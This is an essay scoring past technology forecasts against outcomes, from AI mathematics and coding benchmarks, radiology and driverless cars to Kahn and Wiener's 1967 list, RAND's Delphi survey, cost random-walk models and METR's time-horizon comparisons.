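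The growth rate is still hard to measure. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record to 24 percent in late December 2024. A forecaster who started from that score instead of 2 percent would have predicted only 55 percent for September 2026.

Some people did expect too much. In early 2025 Eli Lifland, whose MATH forecast had been far too low, helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised their estimate to about 75 percent. At that pace, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. But they underestimated revenue. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

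Forecasters were still behind in 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

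### Open problems in mathematics

The largest error was about new mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the researchers gave their estimates.

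Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

*Hurtling through 2026* recounts that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but all failed the hardest problem, and that several got a perfect score a year later. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* described questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as AI's greatest successes in mathematics so far. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous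 open problem in mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured how unusual this was by ranking open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The earlier record for a single year was four. Counting mentions favours famous problems over useful ones, but the ranking doesn't depend on what AI companies choose to announce.

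Counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes discover by searching through many cases, were a minority of the AI results. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share, 21 percent, in the 372 results that OpenAI released in October.

None of this had yet changed much outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected that people who understood the new ideas would eventually find some. So a forecaster could have predicted exactly what AI would prove in 2026 and still have learned little about how it would affect the economy that year.

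### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known forecast that overestimated the pace of AI progress. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five years. He said it might take ten years, a period that ended in November 2026.

Hospitals' demand for radiologists grew. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and that radiologists' average pay was about 48 percent higher than in 2015. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about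 the timing but right about the direction.

He had a point about images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. For half of the women, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. For the other half, software first estimated the risk of cancer, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones.

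Radiologists using the software detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Doctors also found 12 percent fewer cancers between screenings, though chance could explain that difference. Interim results had shown that radiologists using the software had 44 percent fewer readings to do.

Even this large saving would still leave radiologists with most of their work. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on such things as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI cut the time needed for all image interpretation by 44 percent, it would save about 16 percent of their total time. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans.

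Unlike Herbert Simon in the 1960s, Hinton based career advice directly on what machines could do. A country that had followed that advice would now be short of radiologists, because they take many years to train.

### How much code AI writes

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The deadline for the first forecast was September 2025 at the latest, and for the second, March 2026.

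Researchers estimated that AI wrote about 30 percent of the Python functions that American programmers published on the site GitHub at the end of 2024. In November 2025 the software analytics company DX reported that AI wrote about 22 percent of the code that developers at several hundred companies added to their products. The two figures measure different things, but both are far below 90 percent. In February 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that one tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, was producing 4 percent of the public changes to code on GitHub. This estimate leaves out other tools and private code, so it can't be used to test the second forecast exactly, but AI was plainly not writing nearly all code.

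Amodei said in October 2025 that AI was already writing 90 percent of the code at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. His forecast hadn't specified whose code he meant. It was roughly right for the companies that build AI, but wrong for code in general, which is what most listeners assumed he meant. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as a miss on that broader reading.

But the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much more software people get. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

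Releases can increase much less than coding speed because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180 percent, the time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77 percent of what it was. That allows 30 percent more releases. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56 percent until the other steps also got faster. The 36 percent is an assumption chosen to fit the 30 percent result, and extra coding activity isn't quite the same as extra speed, but some limit like this is likely whenever AI speeds up only one part of a job.

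### How quickly people started using it

People took up generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, much faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming compared surveys of all three. In August 2025, almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 55 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI. About 30 percent used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and about 20 percent used a personal computer three years after IBM released the IBM PC in 1981.

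The starting dates matter a little. Ready-built home computers had been on sale since 1977, so the personal computer took seven years to get that far. More importantly, a family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, while someone trying ChatGPT could use a phone or computer they already had, often for free. Generative AI spread quickly partly because phones and computers were already common.

Todd reports that AI assisted with only 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. Most forecasters had expected 4 percent, so their forecasts were again too low. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

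Nearly everyone underestimated the revenue from AI, so it is too simple to say that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects. Companies can earn a lot by selling AI to people who use it for a small part of their work. The forecasts that were too optimistic mostly depended on institutions reorganising around AI, or on a whole profession no longer doing its job.

### Why mathematics and code moved fastest

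A computer can check many answers in mathematics and programming, which helps developers train a model. The model attempts a problem many times, a program finds the attempts that reached the right answer, and training makes similar reasoning more likely. Steinhardt describes an early version of this method, used in the system that set the 2023 record on MATH. Its developers had GPT-4 write solutions, kept those with correct final answers and trained it on them. They did this only to make the layout consistent, but Steinhardt thinks it also raised the score, since a similar method had improved results on another test from 74 to 82 percent.

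Computers can also check new proofs. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of OpenAI's October results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean version states the original problem, but this is much less work than checking a long proof by hand.

Attempts are cheap too. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that the computing for each October result cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get 372 results. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 in total, perhaps less than a mathematician's monthly salary.

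A success rate of 9 percent is good enough for proofs because a failed proof harms no one. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers and repaired 14 others, and the errors caused only some embarrassment and lost time. A taxi that completed 9 percent of its trips would be useless and dangerous. The risk from faulty code falls between the two. A programmer can test code before anyone relies on it, but a mistake in released software can do real damage, which is one reason to expect the number of releases to grow more slowly than the amount of code written.

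Radiology lacks all three advantages. Doctors may not learn for two years that a scan missed a cancer, every test of a new system needs patients, and a missed tumour can kill. The photo test in Steinhardt's contest, which measured whether software stays accurate when someone is trying to fool it, also fits this pattern. It was the only one of the four tests on which progress was slower than forecast, though one test is weak evidence.

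The forecasters of 2021 relied on how older models had performed. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did very badly on MATH, and "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose only slowly as models got bigger. If that trend had continued, making models bigger would not have been enough to do well on the test. But developers also made changes that a forecast based only on size would have missed: they trained models on far more mathematical text, had them write out their reasoning step by step, and had them try each problem many times and take the most common answer.

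Steinhardt did better in 2022 by listing the possible improvements and estimating how many points each might add. Most of them happened, but he forgot that developers would also train larger models on more data.

People who forecast scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, went wrong for different reasons. Based on their explanations, Epoch AI thinks that many ignored the existing trend because the tasks seemed hard. It also thinks many assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous, but the companies did publish them.

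## Large sets of old forecasts, scored

People remember the forecast of 900,000 American mobile phones and the promise of a million robotaxis because both were so far off. Measuring how often forecasters are wrong requires scoring every forecast on a list they wrote in advance, including the dull ones.

### A hundred innovations expected by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright had eight experts from industry and universities grade all 100 for the 2002 paper *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

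The experts graded the forecasts independently on a scale of 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?"), as Muehlhauser explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. This rule was fairly strict, because a forecast failed if five experts chose "Okay" and three chose "Not Yet" (an average of about 2.4), even though most of the panel thought the innovation had arrived.

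About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The experts gave their best grades to cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts straight to homes, and various uses of lasers. They gave their worst grades to human hibernation (listed twice, for hours or days and for months or years), nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* divides the 100 forecasts into nine fields, including materials, defence, and infrastructure and transportation. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, so the rate for the other eight fields combined must have been below 45 percent. If all nine fields had the same number of forecasts, that rate was about 41 percent.

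Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in the underlying technology. As computing became cheaper, more people could afford to experiment with it, and their work helped keep the trend going. This explanation fits the history of chips, but some of the computing forecasts were also easier. By 1967 businesses had bought thousands of computers, whereas nobody had put a person into hibernation. Muehlhauser points out that no one asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought each innovation was, so we can't tell which of the successes were surprising.

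Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They thought they could endorse 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts on the list, which could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations by 2000, or only that most had a good chance. The book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports the first reading. They described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. Each item on the main list should then have had a probability above 83 percent.

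If the forecasters gave every item on the main list a 90 percent chance, their average Brier score was about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. In computers and communication, where 80 percent of their forecasts were right, the same assumption gives a score of 0.17, which is better than 0.25.

A list like this can reveal only forecasts that were too optimistic, because it omits the developments its authors didn't expect. The economist John Kay thinks that someone in 1966 who projected past progress forward would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. Forecasters could therefore name the right computing products and still underestimate how far they would advance. Kay adds that automated shops became technically possible but people didn't want them.

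*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found a similar success rate. Fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. But in the 2022 tournament, AI experts did better than superforecasters on AI.

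### RAND's survey of 1964

A forecast that gives a date can be too late as well as too early. In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation asked experts when they expected future developments in science, automation, space, weapons and other subjects (Gordon and Helmer, 1964, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*). Without ever meeting, the experts answered a questionnaire, saw a summary of the group's answers with some of the reasons for disagreeing, and then answered again, for four rounds in all. This procedure, called the Delphi method, is meant to stop people from simply following the most senior or persuasive member of the group.

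Forty-two of the 82 participants were RAND staff or consultants. Each of the six panels returned an average of 14 or 15 questionnaires per round, so the dates for automation come from a small group.

The experts estimated the year by which each development would have an even chance of happening, and the report ranks the developments by the median answer. Robots for household work, refuse collection and sewer inspection rank between items dated 1979 and 1990. "Automated highways and adaptive automobile autopilots" rank between items dated 1990 and 2010. The table compares these two forecasts with two from other panels.

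| Development | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 | Worldwide coverage in 1969 |
| Widespread robot services, including in homes | Between 1979 and 1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners from 2002, but no robot that does general housework |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No commercial power station |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | Between 1990 and 2010 | Driverless taxis in parts of Phoenix from 2020, but no network of automated highways |

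Communication again did best. The forecast for cars looks quite good beside the promises that companies made around 2016, but its score depends on what counts as an autopilot, which could be anything from a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front to a driverless taxi. The item on robots is just as hard to score, because a robot that inspects sewers is much easier to build than one that tidies a house. Gordon and Helmer seem to have had trouble with it too, since their sketch of 2000 includes "menial robot services" but household robots appear only in their sketch of 2100.

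They admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. For example, they asked when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the third round, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. They then explained that "comprehend" meant only the ability to answer printed questions in English, and the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000. Some of the narrowing may have come from respondents seeing the group's earlier answers, but part of the disagreement was probably about what the question meant.

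The experts also disagreed more about distant events. If the median date was x years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from two-thirds of x to five-thirds of x. For an event expected in 2000, then 36 years away, that range is 1988 to 2024. I. J. Good's 1959 formula for a useful artificial brain divided or multiplied the expected wait by one and a half, which gives almost the same proportions. If the median for car autopilots was near 2000, the opening in Phoenix came within the usual range.

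### Who grades the forecasts

RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) looks back at the survey and concludes that many predictions came true, citing artificial organs and oral contraceptives. But the contraceptive pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960, so that forecast was mostly about wider use of an existing product. RAND was also reviewing its own forecasts, which gave it a reason to start with the successes.

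A forecaster's score can depend heavily on who does the grading. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that 86 percent of his forecasts were correct, while the programmer Dan Luu put the figure at 7 percent. They may not have graded the same set of forecasts, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a gap that large would be unlikely if the forecasts were clear and both graders used the same standard.

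In *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations* (2017), the economist Arnold Kling reviewed the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged, without calculating a success rate, that most had come true, but only in the few years before he wrote, so they had taken up to 18 years instead of ten. Distance learning became common later than Kurzweil expected, and telephones that translate speech were only just appearing. Kling could think of only one thing that arrived early, an electronic book reader.

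Most of these forecasts were wrong about the deadline but right about the direction, so their score depends on which of these the grader counts. Kling himself thought few other forecasters in 1999 would have bet on so much happening even by 2017. The score also depends on how literally the grader reads the wording. Kurzweil expected people to have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies by 2009. Most people didn't, but a smartphone came to do the jobs he had in mind.

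Kurzweil's clearest miss was in speech recognition, a field in which he had built products. He expected people to dictate most text by 2009. By 2017 Kling found that the software on his phone worked quite well, but he still wasn't comfortable using it to write a blog. Kurzweil had roughly predicted what the software could do but overestimated how much people would use it. He also expected roads reserved for self-driving cars by 2019. Kling similarly suggested that there were none yet because the culture wasn't ready, even though the technology was. That explanation is less convincing, because in 2017 no company had yet opened a driverless taxi service to the public.

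Leaving out forecasts that nobody can check is one way to reduce such arguments. The consultancy Bryce Space and Technology collected 769 long-range forecasts from 17 documents and found that 761 were specific, complete and relevant enough to assess. This filtering makes the grading fairer, but someone still has to choose the documents and decide which sentences count as forecasts.

### Cost as a random walk

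Some researchers avoid these problems by forecasting a number that people have measured for years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple method on the costs of 53 technologies. It uses only past costs and no expert opinion. The model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in y, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The last term, n(t), is that year's random shock, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Because y is a logarithm, a steady negative drift lowers the cost by the same percentage each year.

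The usual alternative to the random walk is to fit a straight line through the logarithms of past costs. The two methods treat shocks differently. Suppose a product's price normally falls by 10 percent a year, but a shortage pushes it up. A forecaster using the fitted line expects the price to drop back to the line, while one using the random walk expects a 10 percent fall from the new, higher price. Because each shock has a lasting effect in the random walk, its forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go.

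Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give the formula for the expected squared error of a forecast made τ years ahead:

E = K² (τ + τ²/m)

Here m is the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster used to estimate the drift. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate one year at a time. The second, τ²/m, comes from a small error in the estimated drift, which is repeated every year. The two terms are equal when the number of years forecast equals the number of years of past data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the drift contributes more of the error. Moore extrapolated about five years of chip data ten years ahead, and in a forecast like that, two-thirds of the expected squared error comes from estimating the drift.

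The table applies the formula to a technology with K = 0.15, meaning that a typical shock changes its cost by about 15 percent. It shows the factor by which a forecast would typically be too high or too low. About a third of forecasts would miss by more.

| Years ahead | With 5 past yearly changes | With 20 past yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
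| 20 | 4.5 | 2.6 |

More data hardly helps with next year's cost, but it makes a large difference after 20 years.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from a past date using only the data available then, and comparing it with what happened. They did this for many starting years and all 53 technologies. After they adjusted for how erratic each technology's costs were, the errors followed much the same pattern across technologies. To match the size of the errors, they had to assume that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, which makes the real uncertainty larger than in the table. Trends did sometimes change suddenly, but these changes were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

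Farmer and Lafond's main example is solar modules. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and the price had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980. At that rate, it would reach about $0.14 per watt in 2030. Based on the other technologies they studied, Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

A price of $0.82 is about six times the central forecast. The model's errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so there is also about a 5 percent chance of a price below one-sixth of the central forecast, or about $0.02. The 90 percent range is therefore roughly $0.02 to $0.82 in 2013 dollars. That range is too wide for a company setting its prices, but it is good evidence that solar modules would get cheaper.

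Some energy technologies did not get steadily cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, the price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years without a lasting fall. Nuclear power generally became two or three times as expensive, and for several decades American forecasts of its cost were too low by about a factor of three. A forecaster in the late 1950s who assumed that new technologies get cheaper would have been right about solar power but wrong about nuclear power, which appeared at about the same time.

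### Experience curves

Costs may fall because companies learn from making things, rather than because time passes. An experience curve describes this pattern: the cost of one unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. Lafond and colleagues wrote it in a form similar to the random walk:

y(t) − y(t−1) = ω [x(t) − x(t−1)] + η(t)

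Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production, ω measures how strongly cost responds to production, and η is a random shock. If cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, ω is about −0.32.

They tested this on 51 products and technologies, estimating ω from only five yearly changes at a time. They also gave the method actual future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Even so, its forecasts were only about as good as those from a simple time trend.

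The experience curve and a simple time trend give similar forecasts because the cumulative production of most products grows by a fairly constant percentage each year. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 7 percent a year. A forecaster who only tracks cost over time will find the same 7 percent. The experience curve can do clearly better only when production grows irregularly, and in this data it mostly grew steadily.

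The choice between the two still matters to a government considering whether to subsidise a product. Buying more now will make the product cheaper sooner if production causes costs to fall, but not if costs would fall anyway. Causation can also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when its price drops. The forecasting test can't separate these explanations when production rises so smoothly over time.

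### What a cost trend can't predict

Both methods need several years of measured costs. Nobody could have used them in 2010 to forecast the price of a driverless taxi ride, because no one was selling such rides yet. They also don't predict when someone will solve an unsolved problem. In 1954 no machine could translate well, so there was no unit cost to track, and progress toward a mathematical proof doesn't happen at a steady yearly rate.

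Even with a good cost series, a forecaster who wants a date needs to know how cheap the product has to become. The date is also much easier to predict when costs fall quickly, provided that the trend continues. In the table, the typical miss for a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes is a factor of 2.3. An error of that size moves the predicted date by about eight years if the cost falls by 10 percent a year, but by only about 14 months if it halves every year.

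A self-driving car company could apply the same method to its cars' failure rate instead of their cost. But if it had data on only two yearly changes and forecast ten years ahead, five-sixths of the expected squared error would come from not knowing the rate of improvement, according to the error formula.

The cost data has a survivorship problem too. The test of experience curves included only products with at least seven years of data, six to estimate the trend and one to check the forecast. This excluded products that companies abandoned sooner and ideas that never reached the market. Kahn and Wiener's list includes such failures because they wrote it before anyone knew which innovations would work. Human hibernation, for example, lowered their score but could not have affected Farmer and Lafond's because it never had a price.

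## Which of these cases robotics and AI resemble

Nobody has a cost trend for a robot that does housework or for AI that can do any job, so forecasters reason from past cases. They call the cases they treat as similar a reference class, and their choice of cases can affect the forecast more than anything else. Seventeen years after American mobile phone service opened, the world had about 740 million subscribers. Nineteen years after DARPA's city race, Waymo had about 4,000 cars. Someone who expects humanoid robots to spread like phones will therefore predict over 100,000 times as many robots as someone who expects them to spread like driverless taxis.

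### Seven cases side by side

The table adds one new case, the Falcon 9, a rocket that Elon Musk's company SpaceX builds and launches.

| Case | Measured trend | Could an imperfect version sell? | Cost of an error | Replacement time | Permission needed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home computers | Chip density | Yes | Lost work | Several years | Nobody |
| Mobile phones | Subscribers | Yes | A dropped call | Three or four years | Governments, for radio spectrum |
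| Private self-driving cars | Few public figures on failures | Only as driver assistance | Possibly a death | About 20 years | Road safety regulators |
| Driverless taxis | Rides, since about 2024 | Yes, in a set area with remote assistance | Possibly a death | Riders replace nothing | States, sometimes cities |
| Falcon 9 | Launches | Yes | A rocket and its cargo | Customers replace nothing | The US launch regulator |
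| AI for mathematics and code | Test scores | Yes | Usually a wasted attempt | Users replace nothing | Almost nobody |
| Humanoid robots | Shipments, but not useful work | Yes, for shows and research | Anything from a broken cup to an injury | Unknown | Workplace and product safety bodies |

The average age of American cars and light trucks reached 13 years in early 2026, up from 10.4 in 2008, according to the Korean-language 헤럴드경제 미주판's *새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026). New cars and car loans have become expensive, and cars last longer than they used to. A car's full life is longer than this average age, because most cars on the road still have years to go. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) gives a scrapping rate of 4.5 percent a year, which implies a life of about 22 years.

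Americans own about 289 million of these vehicles and register about 16 million new ones a year. If every new one could drive itself from tomorrow, self-driving vehicles would take about nine years to make up half the total. China might get there sooner because its average car is less than seven years old (Carscoops, *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old*, 2026), though that is partly because many families bought their first car recently. People usually replace a phone after three or four years, so most owners could have a new kind of phone within about four.

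Replacement time limits how fast a better version of something can spread among people who already own one. It had little effect on the early growth of mobile phones, since most new subscribers had no mobile to replace. It doesn't hold back driverless taxis either, because passengers can ride in one without replacing their own car. It matters most for the 2010s forecast that every family would own a self-driving car.

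### Hardware, physical products and regulation

Up to about 2010, the difference between the fast and slow cases fits the common explanation well: hardware improves quickly and software slowly. Chips kept doubling while programmers failed to make computers translate, and Claude Shannon predicted both in 1961. The explanation doesn't fit AI models, which are software and have improved faster than almost anything else in the table. It also doesn't fit humanoid robots, since Tesla's engineers name the hand, which is hardware, as one of the hardest parts.

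AI models improved partly because companies ran them on far more chips, which gives the explanation some support and helps account for why self-driving cars lagged behind. A company can run a larger language model in a data centre, but a car's computer has to fit in the car and run off its battery. However, developers could train driving software in data centres too, so more computing power alone didn't solve their problem.

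A second explanation is that physical products spread slowly because someone has to build each one. This fits the 1967 forecasts, in which experts did much better on computing than on other fields. But mobile phones spread quickly, even though the phones and the transmitters they need are physical. Falcon 9 is a stronger counterexample. Brooks counts 46 launches by January 2018, after eight years of flights, and 582 by January 2026. The running total grew by about 38 percent a year, and SpaceX launched almost twelve times as many rockets in the second eight years as in the first. Brooks calls this a very high rate for any complex technology and admits that he didn't foresee it.

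SpaceX could sell launches while it was still learning to land and reuse its boosters. When a landing failed, it lost a booster that other companies threw away on every flight, and the customer's satellite was already on its way. SpaceX also created much of its own demand. About half of the launches were for the company itself, largely to put up satellites for its Starlink internet service. Brooks mentions an even faster deployment of a physical technology, Germany's firing of 3,172 armed V-2 rockets in the last eight months of the Second World War in Europe. The government paid for the rockets and had no need to protect the people underneath.

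SpaceX has been much slower with Starship, its larger rocket. Brooks's 2018 forecasts for Starship were more cautious than Musk's but still too optimistic. According to Brooks, it had still not reached orbit by January 2026. SpaceX beat expectations with one rocket and missed them with the other, so whether a technology is physical can't be what decides how fast it develops.

Regulation is the third common explanation. Regulators delayed American mobile phones for years after the technology was ready, but some states allowed self-driving cars long before those were ready. In 2011 Nevada became the first state to pass a law allowing them, yet Las Vegas had no public driverless taxis until about 2025. Arizona was also permissive, and Waymo didn't open there until 2020. If regulation had been the main obstacle, driverless taxis would have spread through the permissive states much sooner.

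Regulation explains more now that the cars work, because Waymo expands more slowly where no rules for driverless taxis exist. The law helps predict which cities will get the service next, but it doesn't explain why nobody had it in 2015.

### What the reliability threshold leaves out

The reliability threshold fits the cases better than these three explanations do. It explains why phones and cars differed, and why robot vacuum cleaners and slow delivery robots could work without human supervision years before self-driving taxis could. It also fits Falcon 9, because most launches carry no people and the rockets fly over the sea.

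But the threshold can't explain the failure of machine translation. A bad translation of a scientific article rarely hurt anyone, and people would have paid for a rough one in 1960, but nobody could build a machine that produced one. Household robots have the same problem today. A robot that drops a sock does no damage, yet no company has shown a robot that can do a family's laundry without help. Moravec's paradox, or a lack of recorded touch data, explains this better than safety does.

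The threshold matters only once a system can do the job most of the time. Self-driving cars could do that for much of the period between the 2007 race and the opening in Phoenix. Before applying the threshold to humanoid robots, a forecaster should check whether they can do their job most of the time too.

It also doesn't account for demand. Iridium's satellite phones worked, but too few people wanted them. Companies can also partly choose the threshold. Waymo lowered the reliability it needed by keeping its taxis in mapped areas and paying people to respond when the cars request help. A robot maker could do the same by starting with a factory whose layout never changes.

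### Driving and software on one scale

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares the speed of AI progress in driving, mathematics, programming and other fields. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. An earlier METR study of software tasks found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024.

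For most fields, METR used published test scores. It estimated how long each task takes people and fitted an S-shaped curve linking that time to the model's chance of success. For driving, it instead used figures from a website that collects Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars go between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over or the system gives up. METR converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, with equal miles of each.

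Suppose a version of Tesla's software goes 200 miles between disengagements on average. That is 100 miles at each speed, or five hours of driving. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, the chance of driving t hours without one is

P(t) = e^(−t/5)

This equals one half when t = 5 × ln 2, so the car's time horizon is about three and a half hours.

METR found that Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. In mathematics, science questions and programming, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Models that operate a computer through its screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but they grew about as fast. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the fields. A thousandfold increase in horizon takes almost 17 years at Tesla's rate and a little over three years at one doubling every four months.

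The driving data is weak. Owners volunteer it, and they may use the system only where they expect it to work well. Drivers may also take over because they are nervous, even when the car would have driven safely. Most importantly, the data leaves out Waymo, which METR thinks is probably far ahead of Tesla, because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary figures. The 20-month figure therefore describes only Tesla's driver assistance, and driving software in general may have improved faster.

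The test results on the other side of the comparison have problems too. Tests are easier than real work and simple to score, so developers can easily train models to do well on them. Researchers may also tend to write tests for skills that are about to improve. Some of the human completion times are rough. For one mathematics test, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 problems. *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR's original software study had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range the best models had reached in 2025. A few unusual tasks could therefore noticeably change the estimate.

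These errors would have to be large to close a gap between 20 months and two to six months, so the difference is probably real for Tesla. But a field that is behind may not stay behind. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds. People completed about 73 percent of them, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40 percent. By the end of 2025, the best AI score had reached 72.6 percent.

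The scale also compares different kinds of systems, and a longer horizon doesn't mean a system is more ready for use. Programmers were already paying for a 2025 language model with a horizon of 90 minutes, while a car with a horizon of three and a half hours still needed a driver. At a constant failure rate, the stretch a system can complete 99 percent of the time is about 69 times shorter than the stretch it can complete half the time, so for this car it is about three minutes.

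### Work that someone can check first

A programmer can use a model that completes only half its tasks if there is a quick way to tell which half. Suppose a task takes a person h minutes, the AI succeeds with probability p, and checking its answer takes c minutes. If the answer is wrong, the person does the task after all. The expected time is

c + (1 − p)h

Using the AI saves time when c, the time needed to check its answer, is less than p × h, its success rate multiplied by the time a person would take to do the task. For a one-hour task and a 50 percent success rate, checking must take under 30 minutes. When a computer can check a proof in seconds, even a 9 percent success rate is useful. Checking an AI's reading of a medical scan may mean reading the scan again, in which case c is close to h and the AI saves no time.

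Repeated attempts help when answers can be checked. If each attempt at a problem has a 9 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 25 attempts give about a 90 percent chance of at least one correct answer, which a checker can pick out. Real attempts at the same problem are not independent, so the gain is smaller. A second attempt does not help a machine that must act safely the first time, and each further action is another chance to make a mistake. If each action is safe 99.9 percent of the time, the machine has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a mistake.

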